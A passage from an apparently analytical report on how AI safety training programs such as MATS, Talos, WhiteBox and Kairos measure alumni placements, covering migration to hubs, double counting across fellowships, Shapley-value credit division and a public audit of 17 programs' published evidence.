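These rules also make it unfair to compare placement rates across countries. Suppose a program in London and one in Manila each have 20 alumni, five of whom are good enough for Anthropic's fellowship. If all the London alumni may work in Britain and none of the Manila alumni may work in any of the three countries, up to five London alumni can become fellows and no Manila alumni can. If fellowships count as placements, the London program's placement rate could be 25 percentage points higher even though its alumni are no more capable.

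### Nine jobs in three different counts

A hypothetical program in Asia has 30 alumni. Two years later, nine work in AI safety. Of those nine, six live in hubs, one works remotely for an employer in a hub, and two work for local institutions.

| What is counted | People | Share of 30 alumni |
|---|---|---|
| Alumni working in AI safety anywhere | 9 | 30% |
| Those who live in the region | 3 | 10% |
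| Those who work for local institutions | 2 | 7% |

All three figures are correct. A funder who wants more people working on AI safety will look at the figure of nine, while a university that wants a local research group will look at the figure of two. A program can mislead the university by reporting the nine instead.

Remote workers are the hardest to classify. They live in the region and can run a reading group in the evenings, but their research is for an employer elsewhere. They may also be unable to stay. Anthropic, for example, expects permanent staff to spend at least a quarter of their time in one of its offices.

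Where people started also matters, although it doesn't change the program's 30% placement rate. If two of the six in hubs were already studying in London when they applied, only four moved to a hub. If one of the two at local institutions held that job before the program, the institutions gained only one person.

Alumni who move abroad may also return. Suppose three of the six are on fellowships that end within months, and two of those three then go home. If both find safety work there, the number of residents working in safety rises from three to five. If neither does, that number stays at three, and the total working in the field falls from nine to seven. A program that asks only for a job title would record these two as having lost interest, although their visas may have expired or they may have found no safety jobs at home.

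### What the home region loses and what it gets back

A region doesn't always lose a safety researcher when someone moves to a hub. If there was no safety job in Manila, someone who leaves for Berkeley would probably have become a software engineer had they stayed. The AI Safety Tokyo members who found few openings in Japan may realistically have to choose between safety work abroad and other work at home.

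They may also do better work in a hub. Constellation counts more than 300 visits a week from experts at its Berkeley center, and a young researcher there can get a question answered over lunch that might take weeks by email. When a commenter raised the value of visiting Berkeley, Tan agreed that it was worthwhile for anyone with the means, but said that many potential researchers in Southeast Asia would find the trip expensive or difficult and that the field needed hubs in more regions. Manila had low living costs, widespread English and easy visas.

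A region can lose the people who would have taught others. WhiteBox had a team of three in mid-2024. When one of its founders left that spring, WhiteBox gave more of the work to Kyle Reynoso, a recent graduate who had joined as a part-time teaching assistant in February. He later became learning director, designed the interpretability curriculum and mentored fellows. An organization this small can't easily replace someone like him.

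Reynoso went on to a research fellowship at Pivotal. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* lists GovAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind among its alumni's employers, so London fellowships can lead to further jobs in and around London. But he kept his connection to the Philippines. AI Safety Diliman's *Intro to AI Safety Talk* lists him as a speaker at an event in Metro Manila, attended by 25 people, for a new group at his old university. An evening's talk offers much less than a five-month course, but a speaker who has done research abroad can tell students how to apply and whom to ask for advice.

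Reynoso's earlier career also shows that someone can work for a foreign employer and still do local work. While teaching at WhiteBox in 2024, he had a day job as an engineer for an Australian startup. Tan now helps 80,000 Hours find candidates for other organizations. Depending on where he lives, he could count as a loss to Manila, a resident with a foreign employer, or neither.

Whether the field gains from an alumna's move to a hub depends partly on who would otherwise have taken the job, as it did for Talos. Suppose her research there is worth 100 points a year and the runner-up's would have been worth 80, so her move adds 20. If she could have stayed home and taught a course worth 40 points that nobody else would teach, the field would gain more from her staying, even though her research is worth more than her teaching. The move would be better if someone nearly as good could take over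 the course, or if the hub employer would otherwise have left the job empty. These numbers are invented, but hub fellowships have many applicants and a small Asian program may have nobody else who can teach interpretability, so we can't assume that hubs always make better use of people.

The possibility of leaving might also help the region by encouraging more people to train. Nursing in the Philippines is the usual example, since many students choose it hoping to work abroad and some of them stay. If the chance of a job in Berkeley led 10 extra people to study AI safety in Manila and three of them left, Manila would have seven more trained people than before.

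This argument is weaker for AI safety than for nursing. A nurse who stays can work at any hospital, while someone in Manila who has studied interpretability will find few employers who want it. The seven would probably know more about AI risks than their colleagues, which could be useful in a company or a ministry, but they might not work on safety. Nursing schools also train people in large numbers, whereas a program with 13 students could close if one teacher left.

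Local groups can also produce work that hubs are unlikely to do. Manila Bulletin's *Philippine researchers push for contextual AI governance* (2026) previewed projects from the first cohort of AI Safety Diliman's governance program. One tested how the wording and language of a prompt affect language models' answers to questions about Sara Duterte's impeachment. Another used workshops with outsourcing workers to study how AI changes their productivity targets and how employers monitor them. A third asked how countries that mostly import advanced AI can turn safety principles into enforceable law.

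A placement count would leave all of this out unless the participants also found new jobs. Someone focused mainly on catastrophic risks might consider only the legal project relevant, while a Philippine legislator might value all three. The group depends partly on support from abroad, since its fiscal sponsor is the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Hubs can therefore send money and advice to a region as well as draw people from it, even if none of the region's alumni return.

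### Questions about location for an alumni survey

A survey needs only a few more questions to separate these cases:

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| In which city did you live when you applied? | Someone already in a hub has not migrated there |
| Where do you live now, and since when? | Dates show whether a move came before or after the program |
| Who employs you, and where is the office you report to? | A remote worker can live in one region and work for another |
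| When does your position end? | A nine-week fellowship is different from a permanent move |
| Did visas or location stop you from applying for or accepting a position? | Some people without a safety job could not take one |
| How many hours did you spend last month teaching, mentoring or organizing for people in your home region? | Migrants may still contribute, and residents may not |

"Home region" should mean where someone lived before the program, not where the program met. An Indonesian who attends a bootcamp in Singapore and goes back to Jakarta has returned home, even though Singapore has gained nobody. Nationality is a poor substitute because people may live outside their country of nationality, like the Indian participant in Lyon who lived in Germany.

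Programs should ask these questions more than once, perhaps after one year and again after three, to see which alumni with fellowships in Berkeley or London stayed there. To protect alumni's privacy in cohorts as small as WhiteBox's, a program may have to publish only how many are in hubs, at home or elsewhere, instead of a table of cities.

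## Nine fellowships, 647 alumni and the problem of shared credit

When someone attends two programs and then finds a job, both programs can count that person as a placement. Christopher Clay collected 647 alumni profiles from nine AI safety fellowships and found that 139 of these people, or 21.5%, had done more than one fellowship. Dividing the credit fairly would also require knowing what each program added, which isn't in the profiles.

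### Profiles from LinkedIn

Clay gathered the profiles by hand during a summer research project and published the results on January 2, 2026, in *Where do AI safety fellows go*. The post ends with a request for help in estimating how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. Thomas-Walters's audit, *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, notes that nobody seems to have answered the request, but misdates it to January 2024. People had had months to respond, rather than the years that the wrong date implies.

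Clay chose the nine programs because he thought they could lead directly to a job, though he calls the choice somewhat arbitrary. Only Talos, in Brussels, is clearly based outside the hubs. MATS has offices in Berkeley and London, ERA is in Cambridge, and Pivotal and GovAI are in London. GovAI's *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* also describes a cohort in Washington. PIBBSS chose London for its 2026 fellowship, according to *Three opportunities from Principles of Intelligence*. IAPS is a think tank that works mainly on US policy. The other two are harder to place, because people can join Apart's program remotely and Tarbell trains journalists, who may work for newsrooms in many cities.

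Clay's post has no figures on where fellows lived before or after their fellowships, so it can't show how many moved to a hub. LinkedIn profiles usually include a location, so he or someone with access to the raw data could probably add this.

Clay could include only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and he estimates that they are a third to a half of all alumni. If so, the nine programs have had roughly 1,300 to 1,900 fellows. Coverage also differs between programs. Clay found 218 people from MATS, about half of the 446 researchers reported by its co-leader, Kidd, and 62 from Talos, about 75% of the 83 alumni it reported in late 2025.

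One commenter suspected that the missing MATS alumni had mostly left the field and no longer thought the fellowship worth listing. They also suggested that some senior researchers may have removed the fellowship from their profiles to get fewer messages from strangers. Leaving out the first group would make alumni look more successful than they are, and leaving out the second would have the opposite effect.

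### How many did more than one?

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship | Before this one | After this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 45 (20.6%) | 33 | 15 |
| GovAI | 118 | 24 (20.3%) | 15 | 12 |
| ERA | 84 | 25 (29.8%) | 8 | 17 |
| Pivotal | 67 | 17 (25.4%) | 8 | 10 |
| Talos | 62 | 20 (32.3%) | 11 | 12 |
| Apart | 52 | 11 (21.2%) | 6 | 9 |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 8 (25.8%) | 5 | 3 |
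| Tarbell | 21 | 1 (4.8%) | 1 | 0 |
| IAPS | 12 | 4 (33.3%) | 4 | 0 |
| Total given by Clay | 647 | 139 (21.5%) | 80 | 72 |

The 80 people with an earlier fellowship and the 72 with a later one add up to 152, which is 13 more than the 139 people who did more than one. So 13 people are in both groups and must have done at least three fellowships each. If every fellowship counted all its own alumni, these 647 people would appear at least 799 times, an overcount of about 23%.

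The real overlap is probably larger. Clay points out that fellows are more likely to leave less competitive programs off LinkedIn, so many introductory courses and bootcamps will be missing. The profiles also include people who were still on their fellowships and had not had time to do another.

The program rows add up to 665, which is 18 more than the total. The obvious explanation is that 18 people appear in two rows, and the next column mostly supports this. Anyone in two rows has done another fellowship, so the rows in that column should also add up to 18 more than its total, but they add up to 16 more. The remaining two may be mistakes. There is at least one other small inconsistency, since Clay gives IAPS 12 profiles in his table and 11 in his notes.

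But 18 can't be everyone the nine fellowships share. Clay also counted links, meaning people who went directly from one program to another in either direction:

| Programs | Links |
|---|---|
| MATS and SPAR | 13 |
| GovAI and ERA | 13 |
| MATS and AI Safety Camp | 9 |
| GovAI and IAPS | 9 |
| MATS and ARENA | 7 |
| GovAI and Talos | 7 |
| MATS and ERA | 6 |
| Apart and SPAR | 5 |
| GovAI and Pivotal | 4 |
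| MATS and Talos | 4 |

SPAR is a remote research program, and ARENA is a technical bootcamp. Excluding the rows with SPAR, ARENA and AI Safety Camp, which are not among the nine fellowships, leaves 43 links. If Clay had listed everyone under each fellowship they attended, there would be about 43 repeats. Even if he counted some links twice, once from each end, 18 repeats could explain at most 36 of the links. IAPS has nine links with GovAI, but only four people in its own row did another fellowship, so some IAPS alumni must appear only under GovAI.

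Clay probably listed many people under just one of their fellowships. That would hardly affect the total of 139, since each person counts once wherever they appear. But it would make the percentages for individual programs less reliable, especially for small ones like IAPS.

Talos has 11 links with GovAI and MATS, so some of its placements may also count as theirs. AI Safety Camp has nine links with MATS alone.

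### The 80% who "work in AI safety"

Clay also estimated that 80% of the alumni now work in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. He used AI tools to extract the data, then decided himself whether each job counted. When a commenter asked for his definition and said the figure was surprisingly high, Clay replied that he had worked quickly and had been "eyeballing it a bit". In his post, he asks readers to treat the result as a rough indication.

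Even if Clay classified every job correctly, his figure would apply only to the people he found. If they are a third of all alumni, the true share could be from 27% to 93%, depending on what the others do. His figure would be higher if he counted current fellows as working in the field.

Clay was somewhat encouraged that MATS had reported a similar share for its own alumni. However, alumni who answer a survey or keep a fellowship on their profile are likely to be people who stayed in the field, so both figures could be too high. Talos's own figure for roles it considers relevant was 70%.

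Another commenter asked how many fellows work for the companies building the most advanced AI, and in which jobs. Clay estimated 4.5%, or around 30 people, not counting those explicitly on safety teams, and offered to look into the details. Some of the 30 may be making models more powerful, while others may work on security or policy. It isn't clear whether any of them are also among the 80%. For someone who thinks these companies are the main source of danger, a fellow joining one to improve its models is a worse outcome than a fellow leaving the field, and a placement count should report the two groups separately.

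### Is a second fellowship a waste?

Clay wrote that having more than 10% of fellows go on to another fellowship "doesn't feel enormously efficient". He had expected them to go on to jobs, because none of the nine fellowships is designed to be much more senior than most of the others.

Several readers were less concerned. One described a fellowship as funding and mentorship for a career change, which might take three months for some people and six for others. On this view, someone who does two fellowships is making one longer transition. Another reader had found that about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before, and compared them to students who do several internships before they graduate. A third wondered whether some fellows come back mainly for the money, in which case a grant might help them more than another round of mentoring.

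The programs may also differ in level more than Clay assumed. One applicant commented that MATS and GovAI seemed to expect more knowledge of the field than Pivotal, ERA and Talos. Clay's numbers fit this for ERA and MATS. Among ERA alumni, 17 did another fellowship later and 8 had done one earlier, while among MATS alumni, 15 did one later and 33 had done one earlier. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* reports that people often think of fellowships as a ladder, but proposes a grid with readiness on one axis and type of work (technical, policy or generalist) on the other. Someone who moves from a technical fellowship to a policy one may be changing direction instead of repeating a step.

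Some alumni also take programs out of the expected order. One respondent to MATS's 2024 alumni survey was working on an AI Safety Camp project and had just finished an introductory fellowship on s-risks, or risks of suffering on a vast scale.

Many of these people do seem to be making a longer transition, and a program shouldn't report them as failures. But the second fellowship still has a cost.

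### Five ways to divide the credit

Suppose 100 people attend bootcamp A and then fellowship B. Each would have had a 0.2 chance of a safety job with neither program, 0.4 with only A, 0.6 with only B, and 0.7 with both. On average, 70 of them get safety jobs. Since 20 would have got one anyway, the two programs together add 50.

| Rule | Credit to A | Credit to B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each program counts everyone with a job | 70 | 70 | 140 |
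| The last program gets all the credit | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| The programs share equally | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| Each gets what would be lost without it | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Shapley value | 15 | 35 | 50 |

Most programs use the first rule, usually without saying so. It gives every program a person attended full credit for that person's job, so 70 people are counted as 140 successes.

Giving all the credit to the last program avoids double counting, but it rewards fellowships for admitting people who were about to find a job anyway. Reading groups and bootcamps would get almost no credit, because they usually come early in a career. That would be especially unfair to programs in Europe and Asia whose best alumni go on to fellowships in the hubs. Splitting credit equally would give these programs more, but a program can get a share just because someone attended. If all 100 people had also gone to a useless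 weekend workshop, the workshop would get credit for 23 of the 70 jobs.

These three rules also count the 20 people who would have found jobs without either program. The fourth rule excludes them by crediting each program only with the jobs that would be lost if it alone closed. Without A, the chance of a job would fall from 0.7 to 0.6, so A gets credit for 10 people. Without B, it would fall to 0.4, so B gets credit for 30. The sum is only 40 because each program can partly make up for the loss of the other. The missing 10 jobs would be lost only if both programs closed.

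The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for sharing the gains from cooperation, gives credit for exactly 50. It adds the programs in every possible order and averages what each one contributes:

- If A comes first, it raises the chance from 0.2 to 0.4. If it comes after B, it raises the chance from 0.6 to 0.7. The average of 0.2 and 0.1 is 0.15.
- If B comes first, it raises the chance from 0.2 to 0.6. If it comes after A, it raises the chance from 0.4 to 0.7. The average of 0.4 and 0.3 is 0.35.

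The choice of rule can change how cost-effective a program looks. Suppose program A costs €1,500 per person, like an ML4Good bootcamp, and program B costs €50,000, like Talos. If each program counts everyone with a job as a success, the cost per success is about €2,100 for A and €71,000 for B. If they divide credit using Shapley values, it is about €10,000 for A and €143,000 for B.

But the Shapley value is the wrong number for some decisions. A funder deciding whether to close A should expect to lose 10 people, not 15, as long as B stays open. The fourth rule gives that loss, even though its credits don't add up to the total. Shapley values are more useful for dividing a fixed reward between programs that have already done the work.

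### If B works only after A

If the fellowship is too advanced for anyone who hasn't done the bootcamp, B alone leaves the chance of a job at 0.2, while the other three chances stay the same. The Shapley values are then 0.35 for A and 0.15 for B, the reverse of the earlier result, because A now gets credit for making B useful.

If A closed, the loss would be 50 people, since B would achieve nothing on its own, and if B closed, the loss would be 30. Both figures are correct, but they add up to 80, although the programs together added only 50. This double counting becomes an error only when someone adds the two figures and believes that the programs produced 80 researchers.

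The order in which the Shapley calculation adds the programs also doesn't represent the order in which people attended them. When it adds A after B, it still uses the full 0.7 as the person's final chance. In reality, someone who did the fellowship (B) first would have learned little from it, and would probably end up at 0.4 after the bootcamp (A). An alternative is to use only the real order, in which A raises the chance from 0.2 to 0.4 and B raises it from 0.4 to 0.7. B would then get more credit than A, 0.3 against 0.2. Neither answer is wrong, but they differ on whether A deserves credit for what B could do only because A came first.

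Real programs probably both replace and build on each other. In the 2025 survey behind *Where do MATS alumni go?*, 32 respondents said MATS had improved their skills, 30 said it had strengthened their résumé, and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. A second prestigious fellowship may add little to a résumé that already lists one, as in the first example, but research skills are more likely to build on each other, as in the second.

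The result also depends on who is included, which no formula can determine. If the alumna is included, on the assumption that there would be no career without her, her Shapley value in the first example is 0.47. A's falls from 0.15 to 0.07 and B's from 0.35 to 0.17. Adding her mentor, or the job board where she found the bootcamp, would change the shares again.

### Nobody knows the four chances

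The example works because its numbers are invented. Each real person attends one combination of programs, and nobody can observe what would have happened to them after a different one. Dividing credit between two programs requires four chances, one for each combination (neither program, either one alone, or both). Singh (2026), in *Someone needs to fix talent in AI Safety, Please*, outlines a path through a university group, BlueDot, ARENA, SPAR and MATS, while noting that not every applicant takes it. Those five programs have 32 combinations, and some would have very few people in them.

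Comparing people who attended different combinations of programs can give badly wrong answers. Suppose 100 people finish A, and 40 of them find safety jobs at once. Of the other 60, 30 go on to B, and 15 of those then find jobs. Of the 70 people who did only A, 40 (57%) have jobs, compared with 15 (50%) of the 30 who did both. B appears to have reduced people's chances, although it may have helped all 15 who found jobs after it. The bias can also favor B, because a competitive fellowship picks the strongest people from the bootcamp. Asking alumni wouldn't help much, since they can only guess at these chances.

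### What a shared record could do

Kairos, a nonprofit that runs SPAR and supports university groups, is building a database called Talent Commons for programs to share information about participants and job applicants. Kairos calls it "consent-first" and says people will always be able to see their own records, add to them or leave the database. It is testing the system with organizations in the United States and plans to expand it. Kairos's job advertisement *Head of Talent Operations* names MATS, GovAI and Horizon as the kind of programs that would use it. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes what appears to be the same platform, and says the core software is finished and an early pilot is under way with MATS, Constellation and Kairos's own programs.

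Talent Commons is mainly for recruitment, though it might later also track the impact of programs. Singh says that an organization looking for candidates through another program now asks a contact for the list of applicants who agreed to share their details, searches it by hand and copies out the right people. Those people then fill in another application with many of the same questions. Kairos hopes that Talent Commons will replace much of this work.

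A shared record could solve the simplest part of the attribution problem. If each person had one entry with the dates of every program and job, a funder could count each person once, rather than once for every program that claims them. The record could also show whether 13 or 43 people had attended both of two particular fellowships, which would otherwise have to be reconstructed from LinkedIn. Programs could agree to report how many of their successful alumni had also attended another program.

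Kairos could use such a check itself. It has identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after its programs. It believes it was the main influence on a very large fraction of them, partly because many had taken part only in Kairos programs. That would be good evidence against double counting if other programs' records confirmed it. But Clay found 13 links between SPAR and MATS, so at least some SPAR alumni are also in another program's count.

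Thomas-Walters thinks Talent Commons is most of the infrastructure needed to study what programs add. It could make such a study cheaper, particularly if it keeps records of people who applied and didn't get in. Kidd suggested in a comment on the audit that a database of everyone in the field might show whether MATS makes a difference. But even a complete history of everyone's programs and jobs would not contain the four chances. Researchers would also need to compare similar people who did and didn't attend.

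The record will also have gaps, because people who leave AI safety have little reason to keep a recruitment profile up to date, and some will use their right to leave the database. If the analysis drops them from the denominator, every program's placement rate will rise. Being in the database may also help people find jobs, in which case some of the credit would belong to Talent Commons. Kairos would run the record while competing for funding with other programs in it, which is a good reason to let an outside group do the analysis.

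The gaps may be largest for programs outside the hubs. The pilot is American, and a volunteer group may not have time to join a database or ask past members for consent. If a reading group in Budapest or a fellowship in Manila doesn't join, the record of an alumnus who goes on to MATS may start with MATS in Berkeley.

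## An audit of 17 programs and the programs' replies

In late August or early September 2026, Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, released an audit of what 17 training programs had published about their results. None of the programs had compared its alumni with rejected applicants or any other similar group. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-leader, was among those who replied in the comments. Commenters argued over whether programs have the resources to collect better evidence and whether anyone besides the programs' funders needs to see it, but hardly any disputed the findings.

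### Zero of 17

Thomas-Walters used AI tools to find and extract each program's claims, then checked every figure against the live page.

| What the program had published | Programs out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort ran | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
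| Caveats about method next to the headline figure | 2 |

The manual checks would catch figures the AI tools got wrong, but not reports the tools missed. Even so, the finding that no program had published a comparison group seems right, since Kidd defended MATS at length without mentioning one and no other commenter named one. The finding that no program had set targets is harder to confirm, because a program may have set them in a grant application that outsiders can't read.

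The small counts are less certain. Thomas-Walters names MATS and ARENA as programs that publish their limitations, and also quotes Arb Research's warning that AI Safety Camp's participants might have entered the field without the camp. The number of programs with caveats is three if a warning from an outside evaluator counts, and two otherwise.

Thomas-Walters also goes slightly too far in claiming that every program that discusses its counterfactual relies on participants' own reports. BlueDot's follow-up of its 2022 course used the career plans on people's application forms. Those are self-reports too, but people wrote them before the course could influence them.

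Asking people whether a program helped them can give a badly wrong answer. An article on NextBillion, a website about business and development, describes a service meant to teach farmers better practices. The farmers rated it well in 2024, but an evaluation that included a randomized trial found that it had not increased their knowledge.

Some of the programs with the highest placement rates explained them the least. LASR Labs, a research program in London, makes its claim that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security only in recruitment posts. Talos gave its 70% placement rate in a donation appeal. Neither had published an impact report.

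None of the 17 programs had published anything about whom employers would otherwise have hired. The closest evidence Thomas-Walters found was from 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 headhunting placements where the employer hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering. But these employers may have had other candidates who were just as good. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organizations and researchers have published about hiring, warns that the only available sources are often outdated or unreliable.

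### Which programs the audit left out

At least ten of the 17 programs are in hubs: MATS, Astra, Anthropic's fellowship, BlueDot, PIBBSS, ERA, ARENA, LASR Labs, MARS in Cambridge and Horizon in Washington. None of the 17 is based in Asia. Kairos and its program SPAR are both among the 17, so the programs aren't all independent.

The audit left out ML4Good, WhiteBox, the national reading groups and TARA, a 14-week part-time program. According to *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline by meeting people where they are* (2025), TARA is for people who can't pause their jobs or studies for a full-time fellowship overseas.

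Comparison groups seem to be just as rare outside the hubs. ML4Good's director said the program had not published one, and there is no sign of one from the other European and Asian programs described so far. The audit's other findings apply less well outside the hubs, where some small programs publish more than most of the 17. ML4Good reports a response rate and a full cost per success, and WhiteBox published targets in advance. Other small programs outside the hubs have published no results.

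Thomas-Walters argues that the 17 programs already have the data to compare participants with rejected applicants, because they score their applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details. This criticism is fair for large fellowships but applies less well to small programs. WhiteBox rejected only 40 people in its first round, and AI Safety Tokyo's meetings were open to anyone.

### MATS as a benchmark

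MATS published one of the most detailed reports in the audit, but only 72 of its roughly 157 alumni answered the 2024 survey. Of those who answered, 78% were working on alignment, so the share of all alumni could be anywhere from 36% to 90%. The range is just as wide for the narrower definition, which counts only jobs and internships.

| Assumption about the 85 non-respondents | Working on alignment in any form | In an alignment job or internship |
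|---|---|---|
| None qualify | 56 (36%) | 35 (22%) |
| They qualify half as often as respondents | 89 (57%) | 56 (36%) |
| They qualify as often as respondents | 122 (78%) | 76 (49%) |
| All qualify | 141 (90%) | 120 (76%) |

This range matters when a program in Brussels or Manila compares itself with MATS. If Talos knows what all 83 of the alumni it counted are doing, its true rate could easily be higher than MATS's, even though its figure is 70% and MATS's is 78%.

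The people in the survey also got into MATS when it was much less selective, accepting about a third of applicants in summer 2022. Applications have since grown roughly 20-fold in three years, and the admission rate has fallen almost to Harvard's, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. If a later survey finds a higher placement rate, the reason may simply be that MATS admitted stronger people.

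Thomas-Walters thought the report's most significant finding was that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend, because it suggests that MATS may be reporting a selection effect as the effect of the program.

The 30% is weak evidence for this, though, because it represents only about 22 of the 72 respondents. Even if all 22 now work on alignment and none of them needed MATS, the other 34 people working on alignment would still be 47% of respondents. Some people may also be willing to attend unpaid because they expect the program to make a large difference, just as students pay for a degree. The answer also depends on what people can afford. For autumn 2026, MATS offers fellows housing and meals on top of $5,000 a month. If earlier fellows also received housing and meals, attending without a stipend would have been easier to afford.

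How MATS recruits is better evidence. In a comment on Arb's assessment of AI Safety Camp, Kidd wrote that MATS highly recommends taking an introductory AI safety course before applying. Most applicants had either taken BlueDot's course or come through a personal recommendation. The 34 people may therefore also have been on their way into the field, even if they needed a stipend to attend MATS.

### An unsigned analysis of newer data

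Kidd said that MATS was working on an updated impact analysis. Some results from a 2025 alumni survey are already online in *Where do MATS alumni go?*, which is part of a larger analysis called *MATS fellow selection* (2026). Neither page names an author or is on MATS's website, but whoever wrote them apparently had access to MATS's application scores and mentor evaluations.

The survey had 123 respondents, and no response rate was given. If MATS sent it to all 446 researchers in Kidd's reported total, about 28% answered. That would leave an even wider range of possible values than the 2024 survey did.

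The employment figures also contradict each other. The table puts 83% to 100% of each cohort at AI safety organizations, while the text below it gives 50% to 80% or more. Across all cohorts, the table lists about 101 of 106 people at safety organizations and 86 at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI, so at least 81 people would have to be in both groups. Some could be on safety teams at those companies, but a mistake in classifying employers seems more likely. Until MATS publishes its own update, the 2024 survey remains the better benchmark, despite its age.

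### Speed as the goal

Kidd's main reply was that MATS tries to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. It doesn't aim only for placements that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so it deliberately picks the strongest applicants. In the earlier comment on Arb's assessment, Kidd had preferred acceleration to conversion because training a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship with one of a small number of mentors.

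He also argued that the best applicants would go elsewhere if they had a better option, since MATS pays less and is less prestigious than a full-time job at a safety organization. This suggests that fellows had no better offer when they joined, but it doesn't show how long they would have waited for one. The autumn 2026 fellowship lasts about ten weeks, so someone who would otherwise have found a job a month after it began might start work later, although perhaps better prepared.

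Thomas-Walters replied that acceleration could be easier to study than conversion, because the date of someone's first job in the field is observable. MATS could compare how long it took its alumni and similar applicants who didn't attend to find a first job in the field.

Kidd relied instead on a survey in which 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This figure is separate from the 78% working on alignment. Thomas-Walters had already pointed out that MATS combined the two answers into one category. If half of these respondents meant a 25% chance and half meant 75%, the expected share of publications that would not have happened without MATS is 39%.

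The effect may be clearest for founders. Jesse Hoogland told MATS that the research agenda at Timaeus, an organization that studies how AI models develop during training, would probably have existed anyway, but he thought MATS had brought it forward by more than a year. This is one person's guess, but a founder knows how the work began and what else might have started it.

### Evaluations that only funders have read

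According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in great detail several times but has never published the results. He expects it has done the same for its other large grantees. If so, the audit's zeros reflect only what is public, and funders may know much more.

Thomas-Walters noticed that the best-funded programs tended to publish the fewest details. Kairos, for example, had just raised $50 million with what it called a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people. AI Safety Camp, which has never had much money, was the only one of the 17 to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full.

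Kidd said the camp needed a study because its fundraising had largely failed, while richer programs had little reason to commission one. AI Safety Camp did title its January 2024 fundraising post *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* and cite Arb's estimate in it. MATS doesn't fit the pattern, since it publishes more than most of the 17 programs even though Kidd says it has the most money. But if he is right about the incentives, well-funded programs will publish evaluations only when their funders ask them to.

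Staff at Coefficient Giving have shared some of their conclusions. Julian Hazell wrote in *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* (2025) that the returns had surprised him "after digging into the numbers". *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by another staff member, cites the team's own surveys and many conversations with people who work on AI risk. Such conversations can show that programs mattered to people now in the field, but they leave out people who attended the same programs and did not end up in the field.

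Several commenters wanted to see the evidence. One, who had attempted a brief cost-effectiveness analysis for the funding site Manifund, asked Coefficient Giving to publish at least its rough estimates for grants above $10 million. Another thought public evaluations would help applicants decide where to spend their time and let other donors check the funder's reasoning. That commenter also thought the funder might have a reason for secrecy, since revealing how it makes decisions could corrupt the process, presumably because programs would learn to aim at its criteria.

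A third commenter objected that a grantmaker's job is to choose the best available grants, which is different from measuring what one program caused. Kidd had first suggested that Coefficient Giving's evaluations might be better than independent ones. He later agreed that an independent study by a capable team would be preferable, but doubted anyone could hire such a team. The team would need to understand AI safety strategy, and even experts disagree about which research helps. For example, they disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training models to behave as people want, has made AI safer or done harm.

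This objection applies to only part of the evaluation. Judging whether an alumna's research makes AI safer requires expertise, but finding out whether she entered the field sooner than similar applicants mostly requires careful data collection. An outside evaluator could collect that data and leave judgments about the research to specialists. Coefficient Giving could also publish its findings about past cohorts without revealing how it will score the next application.

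### Is there time to evaluate?

Kidd also objected that evaluation would take too long, in reply to a commenter who had suggested that MATS admit fellows at random from among its best applicants for one round. MATS would then wait 6 to 18 months for its most important results, such as new organizations. Kidd thinks artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, is probably only a few years away, and he described a constant "wartime mentality". A lottery could also drive away some mentors, who volunteer their time and choose their own fellows.

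These are good reasons not to hold a lottery, but they barely apply to a study of past cohorts. As Thomas-Walters pointed out, such a study would not change who gets in or require mentors to take anyone they didn't want. The first MATS cohort began in winter 2021–22, so several cohorts are already well past the 18-month mark. If looking up each person's career took 15 minutes, 500 people would take 125 hours, or about three weeks of one person's time. MATS could spare that time, though a volunteer reading group might not be able to.

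Short timelines also make funding the wrong program a more serious mistake, because donors will have few chances to correct it. A study finished this year could still affect most of the remaining grants, but one that takes five years might come too late to be useful.

One commenter thought programs should stop worrying about whether they work and concentrate on improving. He was confident that they worked, or at least did no harm. But every program uses money and mentors that could have gone to another, and some alumni take jobs that make AI more powerful. He also suggested paying a manager for results on a short-term metric. If that metric were placements, though, the manager could raise it by selecting applicants carefully, without improving the teaching.

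### Coefficient Giving's plan for clearer standards

Thomas-Walters hoped for a shared approach across the field, and quoted Coefficient Giving's remark that it was considering a project to set clearer standards for monitoring. The remark comes from *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026), Coefficient Giving's post about roughly $13 million in grants to 28 organizations that help people move into careers with high social impact, most often in global health and development. The remark was not specifically about AI safety fellowships.

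*Reflecting on our Recent Effective Giving RFP* (Basnak, 2025) had described the same plan in almost the same words 14 months earlier, after a funding round for organizations that raise money for charities. No such standards seem to have come out since.

Coefficient Giving has money for this kind of work. Its *Going Bigger* (2026) lists research on how to evaluate impact in giving and careers as one of the team's four main areas. One of the 28 careers grants will help the ODI Fellowship measure its long-term effect on careers and institutions. The fellowship places economists in governments of low- and middle-income countries. A similar grant could pay for a follow-up of several small AI safety programs at once.

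European programs may have the most to gain from common definitions. The most common grants in the careers round went to career advising and fellowship programs in Sweden, France, Israel, Norway, Estonia and Poland. Coefficient Giving judged them by how many career transitions they could produce for their budgets, so a program that counts transitions generously will look more cost-effective.

Suppose two programs each spend €200,000 and each have ten alumni in new jobs and ten on fellowships. One counts only the jobs and reports a cost of €20,000 per transition, while the other also counts the fellowships and reports €10,000. Coefficient Giving can ask both programs for a list of alumni and correct for the difference, but a small donor who sees only the published figures would probably choose the second program.

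## Comparing alumni with applicants who were narrowly rejected

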